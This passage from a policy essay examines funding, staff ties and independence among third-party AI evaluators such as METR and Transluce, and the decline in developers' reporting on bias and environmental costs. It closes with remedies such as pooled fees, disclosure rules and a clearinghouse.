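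Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64. Part of this gap arises because Reuel and colleagues found the outside studies by searching for tests of these subjects, and a paper about bias will naturally describe its bias test in detail. A developer's report covers a whole model and scores zero for each subject it leaves out. A developer that scored 2.7 on two subjects and ignored the other five would also average 0.77. But omissions can't explain the whole gap, since few developers' reports earned full marks on any subject. The scores also measure only how fully a report describes a test, so a bad test with thorough documentation could score 3.

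The decline is clearest for environmental costs. The average score fell from 2.0 for models released in the second quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for those released in the third quarter of 2025. Scores for bias were more erratic, rising from 0.32 to 1.09 between the second and third quarters of 2025. Each quarter includes a different mix of companies, so following one company over time is more informative. Meta described its bias tests in detail for its OPT model and the first two generations of Llama, but mentioned them only vaguely in its latest release. Google and Anthropic showed similar declines.

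### Why developers report so little

Lack of access to data explains some of the gaps. Only 8% of developers' reports discussed the working conditions of data labellers and moderators, and outsiders hardly covered the subject either, because developers have most of the information. Outsiders also struggle to estimate a model's carbon emissions, which depend on where its data centres are. One interviewee complained that some computing companies won't reveal even a postcode. A foundation could pay for a study of either subject, but it couldn't make companies release the data.

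Developers stopped reporting some things they had reported before, and difficulty doesn't explain why. Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people from companies and nonprofits that build models. One said that the environment had become a touchy subject and companies didn't want to look bad. Another said that their organisation played down bias in the current political climate. Commercial interest also helps explain why developers covered sensitive content most consistently, because business customers worry that a chatbot's offensive remarks will embarrass them.

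Philanthropists probably did not cause the decline. Developers pay for their own reports, and the average score for environmental costs had fallen to 0.5 by the third quarter of 2023, before Open Philanthropy issued its call.

Early funders may have had more influence on which outsiders gained access to unreleased models. Reuel and colleagues considered reports that the UK institute, METR and Apollo Research had written in cooperation with developers, but excluded them from their analysis because they covered other dangers, such as biological weapons. Bias testing was mostly done by other people, using models that were already public. Philanthropy helped build METR and Apollo, but developers chose to give them access, and governments also wanted tests for weapons risks. The same division might therefore have arisen with other funders.

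Researchers who study social impact have other sources of money. The acknowledgements of the study by Reuel and colleagues list public research funders in the United States, Britain, Germany and Denmark, along with the MacArthur Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. Some of this money may have supported the researchers' other projects, and nobody has mapped who paid for the 211 outside sources. Still, somebody paid for these tests and developers did not adopt them, which supports the view that developers decide which methods become standard.

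The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could neglect the harms that most affect people. If regulators based their idea of what outside testing covers on the current group of pre-release evaluators, the division between the two groups could become permanent.

### Money and staff ties among evaluators

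In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) questions whether the evaluators who do get access are independent. He examines the AI Evaluator Forum, a twelve-organisation network that Transluce founded and chairs, according to Transluce's *Governance*. In his account, billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. For example, the chief executive of Guidelight advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and later ran the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, a grantmaker.

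Bak-Coleman asks how readers would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" funded their inspectors. He objects to the funding structure and doesn't accuse any evaluator of falsifying a result. He applies METR's own test of whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust an assessment materially less. He also accepts that a few members, such as the Center for Democracy and Technology, don't fit the pattern.

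In a small field, many organisations will have employed some of the same people, however those people choose their jobs. Suppose 300 people have each worked at three of a field's 30 organisations, picked at random. About 87% of pairs of organisations would then have at least one person in common. A large number of these ties is therefore weak evidence that anyone arranged them, though a tie that nobody arranged can still influence a judgement.

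Specific conflicts are better evidence, and Bak-Coleman (2026) gives several in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*. He criticises AEF-1, the forum's 2025 standard for independent evaluations. Its checklist covers whether an evaluator's staff currently work for the developer or a direct competitor, while the scientific journal PNAS asks its authors about competing interests over the previous 48 months. A researcher who had recently left OpenAI contributed to METR's report on risks inside OpenAI and other companies, but the report's checklist doesn't mention the researcher's OpenAI job.

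In another case, someone on the METR team assessing Anthropic was discussing a job at Anthropic. The checklist still recorded, correctly, that nobody on the team worked for both organisations. Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures for the job talks, so METR had told readers about them even though the standard failed to cover them.

AEF-1 also forbids a developer from controlling its evaluator but doesn't expressly forbid a competitor from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now one of the groups working inside OpenAI. If Anthropic still has its stake, the standard would require Goodfire to disclose it. There is no public evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire. Two American heart associations have a stricter rule for the panels that write their medical guidelines. Members with ties to a competing product may join the discussion but can't vote on the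 affected recommendations.

Evaluators' ties have also become a political issue. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported in September that some White House officials and AI executives considered existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. Critics also singled out people at METR for their ties to effective altruism. Cotra, one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach, is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. She had also led Open Philanthropy's 2023 call, so one household has had links to a funder, an evaluator and a developer. METR's spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended.

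According to Curi, the White House favours having the industry find ways to police itself, and one official said the companies have the most expertise. That approach would give developers more control over testing than they have now. Politicians can object to evaluators' connections without wanting more independent evaluators.

### How evaluators answer

METR responds that it takes no money from the leading developers or their employees. Barnes adds that developers' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they trained their models, so METR has to hire people who might otherwise work for those developers. AI companies and safety officials similarly told Curi that the research community has always been small and that people from the leading laboratories are well suited to judging those laboratories' models.

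The ties exist because expertise is scarce, but they can still do harm. An evaluator can hire a former OpenAI employee for their knowledge and still keep them off assessments of OpenAI for a year or two, though the employee then can't work on the company they know best.

Transluce accepts donations from AI company employees and discloses them. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted gifts. Transluce received nothing from the companies and refuses money that would give a funder editorial control. When it assesses OpenAI, it is therefore judging the main rival of a company whose employees provided nearly a third of its 2025 revenue. The disclosure lets readers take this into account, though they may reasonably disagree about how much it matters.

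The best evidence of METR's independence is that it publishes findings developers would rather not see. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticised an Anthropic risk report from February 2026 for missing the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. In its public August report, Anthropic then said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic called it plausible in a private version that the overall speed-up exceeded a factor of two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

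METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low. But it also considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would have left out the second finding.

An evaluator that refuses a company's money can still be unable to publish its evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR could say that redactions had occurred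 and whether its findings depended on them, but outsiders can't check its reasoning where it relied on redacted evidence.

Findings that embarrass a developer are weaker evidence of independence from donors than of independence from developers. Many of METR's supporters worry that AI is progressing too quickly, so a finding that it is accelerating would probably not surprise or offend them. A better test would be a finding that disappoints both groups, such as strong evidence that a danger METR's donors care about is smaller than they think.

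### What drug trials show about sponsorship

Bak-Coleman also points to drug research, where far more evidence is available. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review from Cochrane, which pools the results of medical studies, compared drug and medical device studies with and without industry sponsorship. Industry-sponsored studies were about 27% more likely to report that the product worked and about 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Standard measures of study quality didn't explain the difference.

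A sponsor can get a favourable result without falsifying any data. Suppose a new painkiller helps 50% of patients, and an older one helps 55% at the full dose but 40% at half the dose. The new drug does worse in a trial against the full dose, but ten percentage points better in a trial against half the dose. An AI developer could similarly favour its own model in a comparison by giving it more attempts or better tools than a rival's.

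The Cochrane result is most relevant to tests that developers run on their own models or pay others to run. As in a drug trial, the sponsor sells the product and gains from a good result.

The analogy is weaker for philanthropic funding, because a foundation that worries about AI may find an alarming result more useful than a reassuring one. If its money biases evaluations, they could exaggerate danger. Some funders have investments in AI companies, which could lead evaluations to understate it. An average across all evaluations might then show no bias even if individual results were biased in opposite directions.

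AI evaluation also has too few comparable studies to repeat the Cochrane analysis. Suppose half of independent evaluations reach a favourable result, and sponsorship raises that share by 27%, to 63.5%. A researcher would need roughly 200 evaluations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found only about 166 outside evaluations in total, on many subjects, so nobody can currently rule out a bias as large as the one in drug research.

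### Honest answers to a narrow set of questions

Funding can also narrow what evaluators study without biasing any result. Suppose a foundation pays ten groups to test for hacking and none to test for discrimination. All ten could report accurate results, pass every check for conflicts of interest and still tell the public nothing about discrimination. A review like Cochrane's wouldn't reveal this gap, because it compares only existing studies.

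Methods that funders have kept out are hard to identify because grant databases list only successful applications. The strongest evidence would be a promising proposal that a funder rejected, that nobody else would fund, and that later proved valuable. No such case has come to light in AI evaluation. This is only mildly reassuring, because researchers may not propose work that a funder has said it doesn't want.

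Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe how a dominant way of judging research can keep other methods out. Someone with a new idea has to match the scores of older methods that others have spent years tuning. Researchers had tried neural networks for machine translation by 1997, but statistical methods dominated for many years. Slow computers and scarce data also contributed to the delay, and benchmarks eventually helped to show that the neural approach was better. Lotfi and colleagues accept both points but argue that benchmarks can delay a change of method even if they don't prevent it.

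They expect the problem to be worse for safety, because people can agree on whether a program has recognised a picture correctly, but they have to decide what counts as "safe" before they can test for it. If the same few organisations make that decision, their tests may become standard before anyone has worked out a good alternative.

Some outside evaluators, however, have a broader focus than others. Transluce, despite its links to the AI safety world, published a report on how models behave towards people with mental health problems. The forum's open letter asked companies to admit several evaluators across different areas of risk, and its signatories include Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League. But none of the four projects OpenAI announced for outside groups is mainly about bias, privacy or the environment.

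### What each remedy would change

Disclosure is the easiest remedy. AEF-1's disclosures could cover the previous four years and pending job offers. Bak-Coleman also objects that the standard lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues would add cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction. These rules would help readers decide how far to trust a finding, and cooling-off periods would remove some conflicts of interest, but none of them would change which subjects evaluators study.

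A limit on any one funder's share would make it easier for an evaluator to survive a disagreement with that funder, but a strict limit could sharply reduce the evaluator's funding. Coefficient Giving supplied nearly all of Epoch AI's listed donations. Under a 50% limit, and with no new donors, it could have given only as much as the other donors combined, $2.3 million, and Epoch would have received 91% less in donations. Even with new donors, the limit would do little to broaden the choice of tests if they took advice from Coefficient Giving. A funder could avoid both problems by paying another organisation with different priorities to choose some of its grants.

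Public money would make evaluators independent of donors and developers, and it already pays for some of the research on social impact. But governments have priorities too, and in AI testing they have concentrated on national security. Public agencies also face the political pressure that led one interviewee to play down bias. Long grants from several governments would protect evaluators from that pressure better than a large annual budget from one government.

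One option that Kalkar and colleagues discuss is pooling fees across developers, so that a company's payment doesn't depend on its own results. An evaluator that earns 80% of its income from one developer risks most of its budget when it publishes a damning report about that developer, but with pooled fees it would still get paid. The AI Evaluator Forum asks for the same kind of protection in its letter, but doesn't say who should provide the money. Even with pooled fees, a developer could still punish a critic by refusing access to its models, unless the law required it to cooperate.

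Someone would also have to decide how to spend the fees. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposes a body that would handle accreditation, funding and independence. Such a clearinghouse could reduce developers' influence, but it would concentrate the choice of evaluators even further. If it accredited only organisations with experience of testing unreleased models, it would favour groups that developers had already given access. It could counter this by reserving part of its budget for new evaluators and unfamiliar methods.

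Assigning tests to different kinds of organizations is the most direct way to address the narrow choice of questions. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes four ways to develop a test: a government can build it, work with a contractor, or give a grant to an outside group, or an AI company can build it. The paper proposes nine criteria for identifying first who is capable of developing a given test and then who is suitable.

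A government would probably be the best choice to run a test involving secret information about weapons. University researchers can develop tests of bias on public models. Only developers have the full data on energy use and the pay of data labellers, so a regulator would have to require them to report it and let an outsider check the figures. Starting from a list of harms would make it obvious when nobody was responsible for one of them. A government or clearinghouse could still leave a harm off the list, so people outside the evaluation field, including those whom AI systems have harmed, would need a way to add to it.
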